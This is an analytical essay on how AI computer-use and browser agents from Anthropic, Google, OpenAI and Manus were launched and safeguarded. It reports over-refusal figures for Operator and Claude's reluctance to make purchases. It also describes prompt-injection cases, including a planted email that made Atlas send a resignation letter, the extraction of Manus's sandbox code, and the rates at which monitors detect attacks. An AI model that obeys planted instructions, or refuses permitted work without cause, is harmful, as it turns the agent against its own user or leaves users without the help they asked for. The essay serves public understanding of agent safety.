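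Claude also seemed reluctant to do some things that weren't on the company's list. After eight hours with the new model, Nearcyan reported that Anthropic had trained it to avoid logging in to accounts and especially making purchases, though it did order lunch after a good deal of prompting. In Interconnects' *Claude's agentic future and the current state of the frontier models*, Claude offered to navigate websites but told the user to send the communication personally. Such reluctance protects users even when a developer has been careless, but persistent prompting could overcome it.

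Nearcyan added that agents built on the previous Claude model had worked better for shopping because that model was much less reluctant to make purchases. A determined developer could therefore build a rough shopping agent before Anthropic launched computer use. For shopping, the new version may have been more restrictive than the old one.

The safeguards left to developers were mostly advice. The demonstration program ran Claude in a container, but developers didn't have to use the program. Axios described Claude as working on a sandboxed virtual machine in the cloud, which was true only for customers who had set one up. By November, according to Amodei, people had connected Claude to Windows, Mac and Linux machines. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had brought Claude onto users' own desktops. The AI Agent Index found no restrictions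 on who could use the 2024 release and listed its guardrails as "unknown". That seems too harsh, because Anthropic had described its classifiers, though the launch posts didn't say how often they missed abuse.

An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Digital Trends was more reassuring, saying that humans stay in control because their prompts direct what Claude does. But a prompt at the start of a task gives the user little control over the dozens of steps that follow, and outside researchers showed on the first day that prompt injection worked against the beta. Keeping a person involved would have helped, but Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, described giving Claude a complex task, making tea and coming back to find it finished. Amodei, by contrast, said the company had warned people not to leave the agent running for minutes at a time.

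This division of work limited what a rival could learn from Anthropic's example. A company planning a consumer agent could copy the classifiers or the model's tendency to avoid purchases. It would learn less about when an agent should stop and ask its user, because Anthropic had left that decision to developers.

### How people judged the launch

In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, found it weird that Anthropic was the first company to release computer use, and thought that letting an AI operate a computer should frighten people. He still called Anthropic's reason for releasing early a reasonable position. He argued that any sufficiently advanced model was always going to be able to use a computer if someone let it, so people needed to prepare. He added that many people never believe an AI can do something until they see it done,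 and that a public release might persuade them.

This is close to the "anyway" argument, but it concerns what models would become able to do rather than what other companies would release. Computer use may have been inevitable by 2027 but not in 2024. Showing people what is coming is a separate benefit that could justify an early demonstration even if no rival were close. But people may not have needed access to the agent, since a convincing video might have had some of the same effect.

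Mowshowitz's main short-term worry was prompt injection, which he said would terrify him as a user. He was only mildly concerned that misuse would go beyond spammers and hackers doing more of what they already did. He also quoted Jeffrey Ladish, who was alarmed by the clear path from this product to smarter-than-human agents with access to everyone through the internet. Ladish said he wasn't telling companies not to build or release it.

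A reader of the blog suggested another argument for releasing early. If developers keep training stronger models without working out what the existing ones can do, unused potential builds up, and someone may later unlock much of it at once. Letting Claude use a computer while it was still clumsy at it would bring out some of that potential gradually. The argument is plausible if the next models are coming anyway, but weaker if success with agents also attracts money and talent that speed up their development.

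Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, came closest to clearing the company entirely, writing that Anthropic "did nothing wrong in this one instance". The reader reasoned that a model capable of killing everyone wouldn't need a company's help to learn to use a computer, and that ordinary measures would probably deal with the ordinary dangers. The reader's one reservation was that the launch was bad to the extent that it drew attention and money to AI and increased competition between developers.

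That exception could determine whether the "anyway" argument works, but the reader did not try to estimate its size. Axios saw the launch as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI were coming to agree that the best way to make AI safe was to release it quickly to developers and the public. But some OpenAI staff criticised the launch, so the two companies may have agreed less than it appeared.

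## Google's Project Mariner: already under way, released slowly

On 26 October 2024, four days after Anthropic launched its computer-use agent, The Information reported that Google was developing an agent that would take over a person's web browser to do research, buy products or book flights. Google's internal name for it was Project Jarvis. Three people with direct knowledge of the product told the news site that it was similar to Anthropic's. Two of them said Google planned to preview it as early as December, together with its next flagship Gemini model. Google kept to that plan and announced the agent on 11 December as Project Mariner.

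### How long Google had been working on it

Google can't have started Jarvis in response to the first launch, because four days isn't long enough. By 26 October, Jarvis already ran on Gemini 2.0, and Google had designed it specifically for Chrome, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing new AI that can automate web browsing tasks* (2024). Google also seems to have had a working version, since The Decoder reported that people familiar with the project had told The Information the agent needed several seconds before each action.

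In early November Google accidentally published an internal preview in the Chrome Web Store, describing it as "a helpful companion that surfs the web with you". Anyone could download it, but outsiders lacked the permissions needed to use it. Google removed it the same day (Android Authority, *Google's secret tool that browses the web for you*, 2024).

Google gave no start date when it announced Mariner, so how much earlier the work began is unknown. The company had wanted such a product for some time, however. 9to5Google's *Google preps ‘Jarvis’ AI agent that works in Chrome* (2024) connected Jarvis with two agent examples Google had presented at its I/O conference in May 2024, and quoted chief executive Sundar Pichai describing agents as systems that work across software under the user's supervision. Also in May, Scott Jenson, a former Google designer, criticised the company for wanting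 a Jarvis-like assistant that would keep users within its products. He thought it feared that a competitor would build one first. Jenson was talking about Google's AI strategy in general, so the shared name may be a coincidence. If he was right about the motive, Google had reason to build an agent whatever Anthropic did, but also to hurry once Anthropic had released one.

Anthropic's launch could still have affected the December date. The Information learned of Google's plan four days after the launch, and Google could have changed the plan in those four days. It could also have done so earlier, because Anthropic offered its beta through Google's cloud platform from the first day, so some people at Google probably knew about it in advance. But Google had tied the preview to Gemini 2.0, and it is hard to believe that Google rescheduled its flagship model to answer a beta for software developers.

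Google could more easily have changed its mind about showing the agent at all, but even that decision can be explained without Anthropic. Google Labs, which hosted Mariner, often launched prototypes before the technology was good enough, according to *Google I/O Afterparty*, Sequoia Capital's summary of a 2025 interview.

### What the testers got

Mariner was a Chrome extension that only "trusted testers" could use at first. It could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google called it an early research prototype that was slow and not always accurate.

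In Google's own demonstration, Mariner took nearly 12 minutes to find contact details for four outdoor companies, and the presenter had to word the request very carefully, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*.

Google reported a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of complete tasks on real websites. That score isn't comparable with Claude's 14.9% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. WebVoyager results also depend heavily on who runs the test. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists two scores for a later Google model, 88.9% on the official leaderboard and 79.9% in testing by the company Browserbase. For OpenAI's agent, the same two sources gave 87% and 61%.

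Google disclosed little about how safe Mariner was. The AI Agent Index's *Mariner* entry lists no published documentation, no safety evaluation by Google and no outside testing. Anthropic had published more about computer use and had let outside institutes test the model before release, but far fewer people could use Mariner.

### Whether Google copied Anthropic's limits

Google probably didn't copy the confirmation before purchases from Anthropic, though it might seem the likeliest safeguard to have been copied. Anthropic's product had no such feature because Anthropic had left that step to developers. Anthropic did advise developers to have a person oversee sensitive tasks, but Pichai had talked about supervision months earlier, and any company whose agent can spend a customer's money is likely to think of asking first.

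Google adopted the active-tab rule because Mariner ran inside the user's own browser. The user might be logged in to email and a bank there, so Google had a stronger reason than Anthropic to keep its agent away from other pages. Claude worked with a whole desktop, where a limit on tabs would have made little sense, and Anthropic dealt with the same danger by telling developers to run it on a separate virtual machine. Google's rule also meant that Mariner couldn't work out of the user's sight.

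The two companies' defences against prompt injection were more alike. Anthropic had trained Claude to resist planted instructions, and Google said it was working to make Mariner put the user's instructions ahead of a website's. The similarity is weak evidence that Google copied Anthropic, because every agent that reads web pages is exposed to the attack. The successful attacks on Claude in October may have made Google take the problem more seriously, but Google didn't mention Anthropic in its announcement.

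Google was stricter than Anthropic about who could use its agent. It kept testing with a small group, which Anthropic could also have done in October. The "anyway" argument assumes that the developer going first is more careful than its rivals, but here the rival's release was more restricted.

### From prototype to product

In 2025 Google opened Mariner to adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States and dropped the active-tab rule. Mariner now ran on virtual machines and could work on up to 10 tasks at once. It was supposed to hand control back to the user when a site asked for a password or payment details. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* warned that these safeguards might fail and told users to supervise the agent closely where mistakes could matter. Such supervision is probably difficult when 10 tasks are running.

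Developers waited longer, until Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model on 7 October 2025, 350 days after Anthropic launched its beta. Versions of the model had already been powering Mariner, according to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). The release was Google's closest equivalent to that beta, since developers again ran the computer and the model sent back clicks and keystrokes.

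Google handled more of the protection itself than Anthropic had in 2024. A separate safety service checked each action the model proposed and could block the action or require a person to confirm it. Google's terms prohibited developers from bypassing a required confirmation.

Google did not assess the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, reasoning that the model could control only browser and mobile interfaces. That seems hasty, because a person can do a lot through a browser, including running servers and moving money. Anthropic had also judged that computer use added little extreme risk, but only after considering each of the dangers in its own policy.

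Google didn't extend the feature to desktop software until 24 June 2026 (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*), 20 months after Claude could first operate a desktop. If Anthropic's launch had set off a race to match its product, Google would probably have added desktop support sooner.

By 2026 developers could also turn off some of the protections. According to *Computer use*, Google's guide for developers, the prompt injection detector is off by default. Developers can disable some of the checks that trigger a confirmation, and the guide shows how to do this for file changes.

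In March 2026 Google moved some of Mariner's staff to higher-priority projects as the industry turned towards coding tools, according to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*. Google closed Mariner on 4 May with a notice that its technology had "voyaged to other Google products", quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026).

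### Google's agent in Chrome

Google had put an agent into Chrome by then. On 28 January 2026, Google began offering "auto browse" to American subscribers to AI Pro and Ultra (9to5Google, 2026). The agent fills in forms, compares travel prices, makes appointments and puts shopping in a cart. With the user's permission, it can sign in to websites through Google's password manager.

The month before, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, had explained how Google planned to protect it. The main model reads web pages and is therefore always open to prompt injection, so Google surrounded it with other checks:

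1. The main model proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. A second model decides whether the action serves the user's goal, and vetoes it if not. It sees only a description of the action and never the web page, so planted text can't reach it directly.
3. Chrome limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe could use the recipe site and the grocery shop but not the user's email.
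4. Another program scans each page for planted instructions and can stop the agent from acting on them.
5. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, buys something or sends a message.

According to Parker, the limit on websites extends Chrome's long-standing rules for keeping one site from reading another's data, and the second model draws partly on earlier research, some of it from Google DeepMind. None of these main ideas came from Anthropic. The first launch may have helped in one way, because Google also trained Gemini on known attacks, which could include some that researchers first tried on Claude.

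Google has gradually made the agent available to more people. It reached India in October 2026, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*. McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google added subscribers to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India in December. Google has not brought back the active-tab rule. At launch, users could leave the agent working in a background tab and run several tasks at once, according to *Google begins rolling out Chrome's "Auto Browse" AI agent today*.

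| Mariner in December 2024 | Chrome's agent in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open only to trusted testers | Open to paying subscribers in the United States and India |
| Acts only in the active tab | Can work in background tabs, but only on relevant websites |
| Asks before purchases | Also asks before messages, sign-ins and visits to sensitive sites |
| Google is training the model against prompt injection | Training continues, with a second model and a page scanner as well |

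Another Google agent, Gemini Spark, has been able to use Chrome with the user's logged-in accounts since July 2026. According to Sood's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026), it too needs approval for sensitive actions. So Google has kept the confirmation step in its consumer agents while giving them much more access.

### What the four checks show

Google was almost certainly building its agent before the first launch. It used its own Gemini models, so Anthropic didn't supply the technology either.

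The first launch probably didn't make Google ship much sooner. The plan for December existed within four days, and Google then took almost a year to offer developers a comparable model and 15 months to put an agent into Chrome. This evidence is only moderately strong, because a single account from inside Google of a changed schedule could overturn the conclusion. It is also moderately likely that Google would have chosen the same safeguards without Anthropic's example. The most distinctive ones came from Chrome's security rules and published research, and Anthropic's product lacked Google's confirmation step.

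This is a mixed result for the "anyway" argument. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done much harm by speeding Google up, but it doesn't seem to have made Google's agent safer either, which was supposed to be a benefit of going first.

Google also only loosely fits the claim that rivals would *soon* release an agent. If Anthropic's launch did not affect Google's schedule, the time until Google would have launched anyway (T in the simple model) was less than two months for a prototype open to a few testers, but about 15 months for an agent in Chrome. In that model, a longer wait makes launching first harder to defend. Google's plans alone were little reason for Anthropic to release computer use to the public in October 2024.

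## OpenAI's Operator: a rival that waited, then shipped with more safeguards

OpenAI released Operator to paying customers 93 days after Anthropic's beta, before Google had opened Mariner to subscribers. If Anthropic's launch sped up any leading rival, it was most likely OpenAI. OpenAI's staff also criticised Anthropic's launch more openly than anyone at Google did.

### What OpenAI was building before October 2024

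On 7 February 2024, more than eight months before the first launch, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing software that would take over a customer's device. It would click and type for users who asked it to copy figures from a document into a spreadsheet or fill in an expense report. The article described OpenAI as hustling to release the product while rivals caught up with ChatGPT, and the rival it named was Google. Reuters' *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (2024) added that the software would handle web tasks such as booking flights. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI's next AI product could be after your job (again)* (2024), device tasks and web tasks would be handled by two separate agents, neither with a known launch date.

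The research behind Operator seems to have begun in 2022 or 2023. Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, said in a 2025 interview that the team had spent "two, maybe three years" teaching the model to understand a web page well enough for the final stage of training (Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*). The team called the project "World of Bits 2", after a 2017 OpenAI platform on which agents had tried to learn internet tasks with a mouse and keyboard. Chu thought the first attempt had mainly lacked scale, and guessed that training now used about 100,000 times as much computing power.

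On 13 November 2024, 22 days after the first launch, OpenAI's leaders told staff they planned to release Operator in January as a research preview and through the API, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024). Of OpenAI's several agent projects, a general-purpose tool for the web browser was the closest to completion. Chu put the research team at six to eight people, who couldn't have built such a tool in three weeks.

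### The delay and the complaints about Anthropic

In January 2025 The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed Operator. According to Landymore's account of that report, *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, an OpenAI employee explained that an agent controlling a computer faces more attacks than a chatbot and can do more damage if one succeeds. Some OpenAI employees were surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since Anthropic had acknowledged the danger and then mostly advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Dataconomy (2025) also reported that safety testing had lengthened Operator's development.

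It isn't clear how long the delay was. If OpenAI postponed the product at all, it probably did so before November, when it gave staff the January date that it went on to meet. "Delay" might only mean that OpenAI released its agent after Anthropic and Microsoft released theirs. The developer version was also planned for January but didn't come out until 11 March, 140 days after Anthropic's launch.

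Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder whom the company lists among Operator's leadership, criticized Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. The Decoder reported his remark in a January update to *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024).

Zaremba's charge is partly unfair, because Anthropic had taken some precautions. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, most of them on Anthropic's safeguards research team, later described how the company also monitored computer use, for which spam and fraud were known risks, by having a model summarise records of it. But such monitoring mainly protects the public from people who misuse the tool. Zaremba's criticism was stronger on protecting users from malicious websites, because attacks on the beta had worked on the first day.

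His remark also implies a double standard, in which a company known for caution can release something that would get another company into trouble. If so, a cautious developer that releases first may make a risky kind of product look respectable. Fear of criticism, by contrast, seems to have encouraged OpenAI to add more protection. But a complaint about a competitor is weak evidence for either effect, and OpenAI's staff had an obvious interest in presenting their late product as the responsible one.

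### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI first had its own staff attack a version of Operator with no safeguards. It then added safeguards and invited outside testers from 20 countries to try to get around them. The testers used mock websites and emails to avoid hurting anyone, and OpenAI acknowledged that they may therefore have missed the worst cases.

OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. Operator can buy shoes, for example, but has to ask the user before it pays. It is not allowed to trade stocks. OpenAI published test results for most of the resulting safeguards, whereas Anthropic's launch posts had not included comparable rates.

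| Danger | Operator, January 2025 | Claude computer use, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refused 97% in a test of harmful tasks; many gambling, drug and gun sites blocked | Classifiers, and training to avoid some activities |
| Unwanted purchases, emails or deletions | Asked first in 92% of the cases that required it | Confirmation left to developers |
| Banking and high-stakes decisions | Refused in 94% of test cases | Oversight left to developers |
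| Mistakes on email and financial sites | Pauses if the user leaves or becomes inactive | Advice to keep Claude away from sensitive data |
| Exposure of passwords and card numbers | User takes over, and screenshots stop | Left to developers |
| Prompt injection | Model fell for 23% of test scenarios; a separate monitor detected 99% of another set | Training to resist it |

The 92% figure for confirmations comes from 607 tasks in 20 categories. Operator failed to ask in about one in twelve of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations still reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by roughly 90%. Some of that reduction depends on users reading the question before they agree, and people tend to read less carefully the more often a program asks.

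For email and other sensitive sites, OpenAI added a "watch mode" that stops the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This resembles Google's rule that Mariner could act only in the active tab, but it applies to far fewer sites. OpenAI did not say how many mistakes users caught this way.

Operator's refusals made it less useful. On a standard test of overcaution, it handled 55% of harmless requests properly, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious. A company that cared only about catching up with Anthropic would probably not have accepted such a large loss.

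OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. With no protection, 62% of them worked on the new model. Instructions to be careful reduced this to 47%, and training reduced it to 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI's staff reviewed those by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

A second model, the monitor, watches the screen and pauses the task if it detects a likely attack. It caught the one concerning scenario and missed one of 77 attempts that OpenAI collected from its testing sessions. These numbers mostly describe attacks that OpenAI already knew about. When testers came up with new ones during one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day. That was fast, but the 79% is probably the better guide to how the monitor would do against new attacks.

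The monitor also stopped for 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Even at that rate, false alarms can add up over a long task. Keegan (2025), in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, noted that Operator took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz in one of OpenAI's demonstrations. If every step carried the same independent chance of a false alarm, a task of that length would be interrupted about 40% of the time. The true figure is likely lower because the screens within a task resemble one another. Willison relayed one false alarm in which Operator stopped to warn a user about a suspicious sentence that the user had written as a meme caption.

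OpenAI also tested Operator for extreme dangers, using biological research tasks and tasks that a model would need to do to copy itself and acquire resources. Operator completed 1% of the biological tasks. It browsed well but kept misreading long strings of characters on the screen. The two companies reached the same conclusion about extreme risk, but OpenAI had tested the screen-based skills more directly.

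None of this convinced Willison, who expected people to find many new attacks once they could use the product. On launch day he advised users to start a fresh session for each task, so that Operator would not stay logged in to sites from the previous one.

Relatively few people could try Operator at first. It required OpenAI's $200-a-month Pro plan, and OpenAI said it was releasing the agent slowly for safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025). But OpenAI released it to ordinary consumers, while Anthropic had released its beta to developers.

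### How much of the difference came from the type of product

OpenAI controlled Operator's browser, whereas Anthropic's customers ran the computer that the model used. A fairer comparison is with the version OpenAI released to selected developers in March 2025, because those developers also ran the computer themselves.

That version was much more like Anthropic's. OpenAI supplied a ready-made container, as Anthropic had, and recommended isolating the agent and having a person review its actions. It warned that developers could weaken the model's refusals by changing its instructions, and that a successful prompt injection could do more damage on a whole computer than in a browser. But OpenAI kept two of Operator's protections, the automatic checks for planted instructions and for sensitive sites. It also started with a selected group of developers, whereas Anthropic had opened a public beta.

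Anthropic later moved closer to Operator's approach with its own browser agent, an extension that puts Claude in Chrome. The extension asks before it publishes, buys or shares personal data, and users choose which sites it may visit. In Anthropic's 123 test cases, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent worked without supervision, which Anthropic didn't recommend. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

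OpenAI was probably not much more cautious than Anthropic in general. It had a consumer product to protect, and Google and later Anthropic added the same confirmations to their own products. The clearest sign of extra caution is that OpenAI published how often its safeguards failed, when it could have released them without doing so.

### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

In 2025, OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to a model based on its newer o3, with better safety training for web tasks, according to *OpenAI Updates Operator With o3 Model for Safer Web-Based Agent Tasks*. The developer version stayed on GPT-4o.

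On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent". The new agent combined Operator with Deep Research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. Deep Research read long articles well but couldn't fill in forms, and Operator was the reverse. The team had noticed that people kept giving Operator tasks that needed both, such as researching a trip and then booking it. The new agent could also run code and open a user's files in services such as Google Drive.

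These additions made mistakes more serious. Isa Fulford of the ChatGPT agent team told Sequoia Capital that Deep Research could only read, but an agent that can act might complete a shopping task by buying a hundred versions of the item. The agent still asked the user before taking destructive actions. The team also kept a monitor, which Chu compared to antivirus software because OpenAI could update it whenever a new attack appeared.

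Chu also said the product was attractive because a user could give the agent a task and step away, in one case for half an hour. That is hard to combine with safeguards that rely on someone watching, since longer tasks make an agent more useful mostly because nobody has to sit through them.

ChatGPT agent reached four million paying weekly users around its launch, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users at the time, but fell below one million within a few months, a person with knowledge of the product told The Information. People didn't quite know what to use a general-purpose browser agent for. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The weak demand limited how much harm these agents could do in 2025, but it also left few users for a more careful developer to win from a less careful one.

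In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent works in the user's own browser, as Mariner first had. Operator had used a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. Atlas kept watch mode and added a logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that within days people were posting demonstrations of successful prompt injections. Like Google, OpenAI had kept the original safeguards while giving the agent access to far more.

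By 2026 OpenAI was building a "superapp" that would combine chat, coding and browsing and use the customer's computer, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The Information had described a similar assistant in February 2024, one that takes over the device and works across programs.

### A problem OpenAI doesn't expect to solve

Eleven months after releasing Operator, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It made the admission in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which explains how the company looks for weaknesses before criminals do:

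1. A language model, trained by trial and error to attack Atlas, proposes a piece of text to plant.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent against the text and returns the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outsiders can't see.
3. The attacking model revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked, and adjusts the monitors and other safeguards around it.

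The attacking model found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI had already given Atlas users an agent trained against attacks of this kind. It also asked users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid vague instructions, such as telling the agent to do whatever their email requires.

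Security researchers doubted that this was enough. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, because nobody has set clear limits on whose instructions an agent should follow. Ordinary browsers treat every website as untrusted, he said, while browser agents let a site's content influence what they do. George Chalhoub of University College London warned that prompt injection can turn an agent against its own user.

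Their criticism seems right about the technology. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how often attackers succeed in practice, and by December 2025 there was little sign of serious damage. *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classed the risks as a hazard and noted that nobody had reported a specific harm. Attackers may have had little reason to target these agents while so few people used them.

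OpenAI admits that prompt injection is still unsolved, so if the company had waited for a solution, Operator would still be unreleased. OpenAI used the extra time to add confirmations and a monitor and to take measurements, and its leaders eventually decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Did Anthropic's launch push OpenAI or warn it?

OpenAI was working on its agent long before October 2024 and built it on its own models, so Anthropic neither started the project nor supplied the technology. Anthropic's effect on the launch date is harder to judge, because the date depended on how much risk OpenAI's leaders would accept, and a competitor's release could have made them accept more.

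Some evidence fits that explanation. OpenAI told its staff about the January date only three weeks after the first launch. It was certainly paying attention to Anthropic, since it published a chart comparing its model's OSWorld scores with Claude's, and reported 38.1% against a previous best of 22.0%. Willison thought Operator's interface closely resembled Anthropic's demonstration, although a chat panel beside a picture of the screen is a fairly obvious design.

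But OpenAI had other reasons to release an agent that winter. Bloomberg reported that the company was getting diminishing returns from its costly efforts to build more advanced models, and Google was about to preview its own browser agent. According to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, OpenAI had also made clear that its agent wouldn't arrive before 2025, though it is unclear whether it said so before or after Anthropic's launch. And if OpenAI's leaders had badly wanted to answer Anthropic, they could have released a rougher version in November.

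No one at OpenAI appears to have said publicly that Anthropic's launch changed Operator's release date. Chu and two colleagues discussed the project's history with Sequoia Capital at some length and never mentioned Anthropic, but the interviewers didn't ask why Operator came out in January. It's quite possible that Anthropic's launch sped up the release by some weeks, or even a few months. A year is hard to believe, since OpenAI had reportedly been hurrying to release an agent since February 2024.

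The more hopeful explanation is that the first launch gave OpenAI a reason to do better. OpenAI's staff were surprised by the launch's low standard, so they must already have held a higher one. Their worries about prompt injection probably didn't come from Anthropic either, as researchers had known about such attacks for years. The public attacks on Claude may still have strengthened the case for more testing, and Zaremba's remark suggests that OpenAI was thinking about how people would compare the two products. If so, Anthropic improved Operator by providing a warning. The "anyway" argument instead relies on rivals copying a good example, but Anthropic's product lacked Operator's most important safeguards.

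Operator also casts doubt on the assumption that the developer going first has the safer product. Suppose the two agents were equally harmful per user, so drawing customers away from OpenAI did not reduce harm. In the simple model, with rivals due after three months, no acceleration and the other invented numbers unchanged, launching first raises total harm from 210 units to 240. Anthropic's example would have to reduce the harm from rivals' products by about 20% to offset that increase.

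Launching first would have added much less harm if Anthropic's beta had few users. If it had a tenth as many users until January as the later market, launching first would have added only 3 units of harm, which a 2% improvement in rivals' products would have offset.

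## Manus: a competitor built on the cautious developer's own model

Butterfly Effect, the start-up that launched Manus on 6 March 2025, built its agent largely on Anthropic's models, whereas Google and OpenAI built theirs on their own. Anthropic could have refused to sell Butterfly Effect access to its models, so it is hard to count Manus as a competitor that would have launched regardless of what Anthropic did.

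Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022. Its first product, a browser extension called Monica, let people use several companies' models through one interface. Manus was a far more ambitious product, which its chief scientist, Yichao Ji, called "truly autonomous", according to Fortune. The company promoted it for screening résumés, planning trips and analysing stocks. A demonstration video went viral, and people rushed to get invitations.

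Shawn Wang told ChinaTalk that Manus had consistently beaten Operator when members of his Latent Space community ran the two side by side. Other users complained to Fortune that Manus was slow, made factual mistakes and sometimes crashed before finishing. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it half-finished and suspected that the company hoped to attract investors by being first.

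### How Manus works

Within days of the launch, an X user called Jian asked Manus for the code that ran in its sandbox and received it. Jian concluded that the agent was Claude with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source package that lets a model operate a web browser. Ji then confirmed the basic design, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). He said Manus used "Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1" and several fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. His team was also testing the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7.

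Tao Zhang, the company's chief product officer, gave more detail in a 2025 talk. A typical task goes roughly like this:

1. Manus starts a virtual machine in the cloud, with its own files, command line and Chromium browser.
2. A planning agent works out which tool to use next, and Manus passes its reasoning to the main agent.
3. If the next step is on a website, the main agent gets the visible text, a screenshot and a second screenshot with boxes around everything it can click.
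4. The main agent acts, looks at the result and continues, usually for 30 to 50 steps.

This account comes from ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud-Based Virtual Machines and Extended Context* (2025), a summary of the talk. The summary gives the wrong year for the launch and a total of 27 tools, so some of the smaller details may be wrong.

### Whether Manus needed the computer-use launch

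Anthropic sold two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It released the first in June 2024 and the second that October, with the computer-use beta. Anthropic had trained the second to find the right point to click in a screenshot. If "v1" means the June model, Manus depended on Anthropic's ordinary model sales and could have launched even if Anthropic had never offered computer use.

Ji's statement is the best evidence, because he designed the system and was describing it only days after the launch. "v1" would also be an odd name for the October model. But The Decoder paraphrased him, and neither Fortune nor ZenML identifies the version. Fortune mentions only "Claude", and ZenML mentions Claude 3.5 Sonnet without specifying which release.

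The design of Manus also fits the June model, because putting a box around each button makes the October version's ability to measure pixels much less necessary.

There are reasons for doubt. Zhang said the team had tested every available model in the five months before the launch, which would include the October version, so it seems strange that they would choose the older one. Perhaps they liked that the older Claude was less reluctant to make purchases, as Nearcyan had found, but that is only a guess. Zhang also praised Anthropic for training its models specifically to use computers and browsers. But Manus had moved to Claude 4 by the time of his talk, so he may have been thinking of later models.

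Manus probably launched on Anthropic's June model. It controlled the browser with its own tools and parts of Browser Use. Even if it relied on the better October model, Anthropic could have released that model without a computer-use feature.

### A rival that Anthropic supplied

The "anyway" argument depends on the cautious developer being unable to prevent a rival's launch. That is much less convincing when the rival is the developer's customer. Manus spent $1 million on Claude in its first 14 days. Anthropic later invited Zhang to speak, and he joked that the size of the bill was the reason.

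Launching computer use and selling Claude to Manus were separate decisions, though, and Anthropic could have done either without the other. If Manus ran on the June model, the harm it did should be attributed to the sale of Claude rather than to the first launch. By the same reasoning, a defender of the first launch can't cite Manus as proof that Anthropic was powerless.

Anthropic would have had difficulty refusing Butterfly Effect access to its model before Manus launched in March 2025. Butterfly Effect was a small company, and Anthropic may not have known what it was building. Anthropic could still have cut Manus off once it became famous, while the agent was available by invitation only.

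Anthropic could also have kept selling Claude but set conditions, such as requiring a confirmation before every purchase. Google later set a similar condition when it banned bypassing confirmations. Conditions of sale influence a rival more reliably than a good example does, because a rival that ignores them can lose access to the model.

### Whether another model could have replaced Claude

Without Claude, Butterfly Effect would probably have had to launch later or with a much worse agent. A defender of Anthropic could reply that the company would simply have bought a different model, but Zhang's account suggests otherwise, at least for early 2025. He said that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized that it was in the middle of a long task, and that the other models stopped after one to three rounds, treating the information they had as enough to answer. That made them useless for a task that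 takes 30 steps. Zhang was speaking as Anthropic's guest and may have been generous, but his company's spending on Claude suggests that he meant it.

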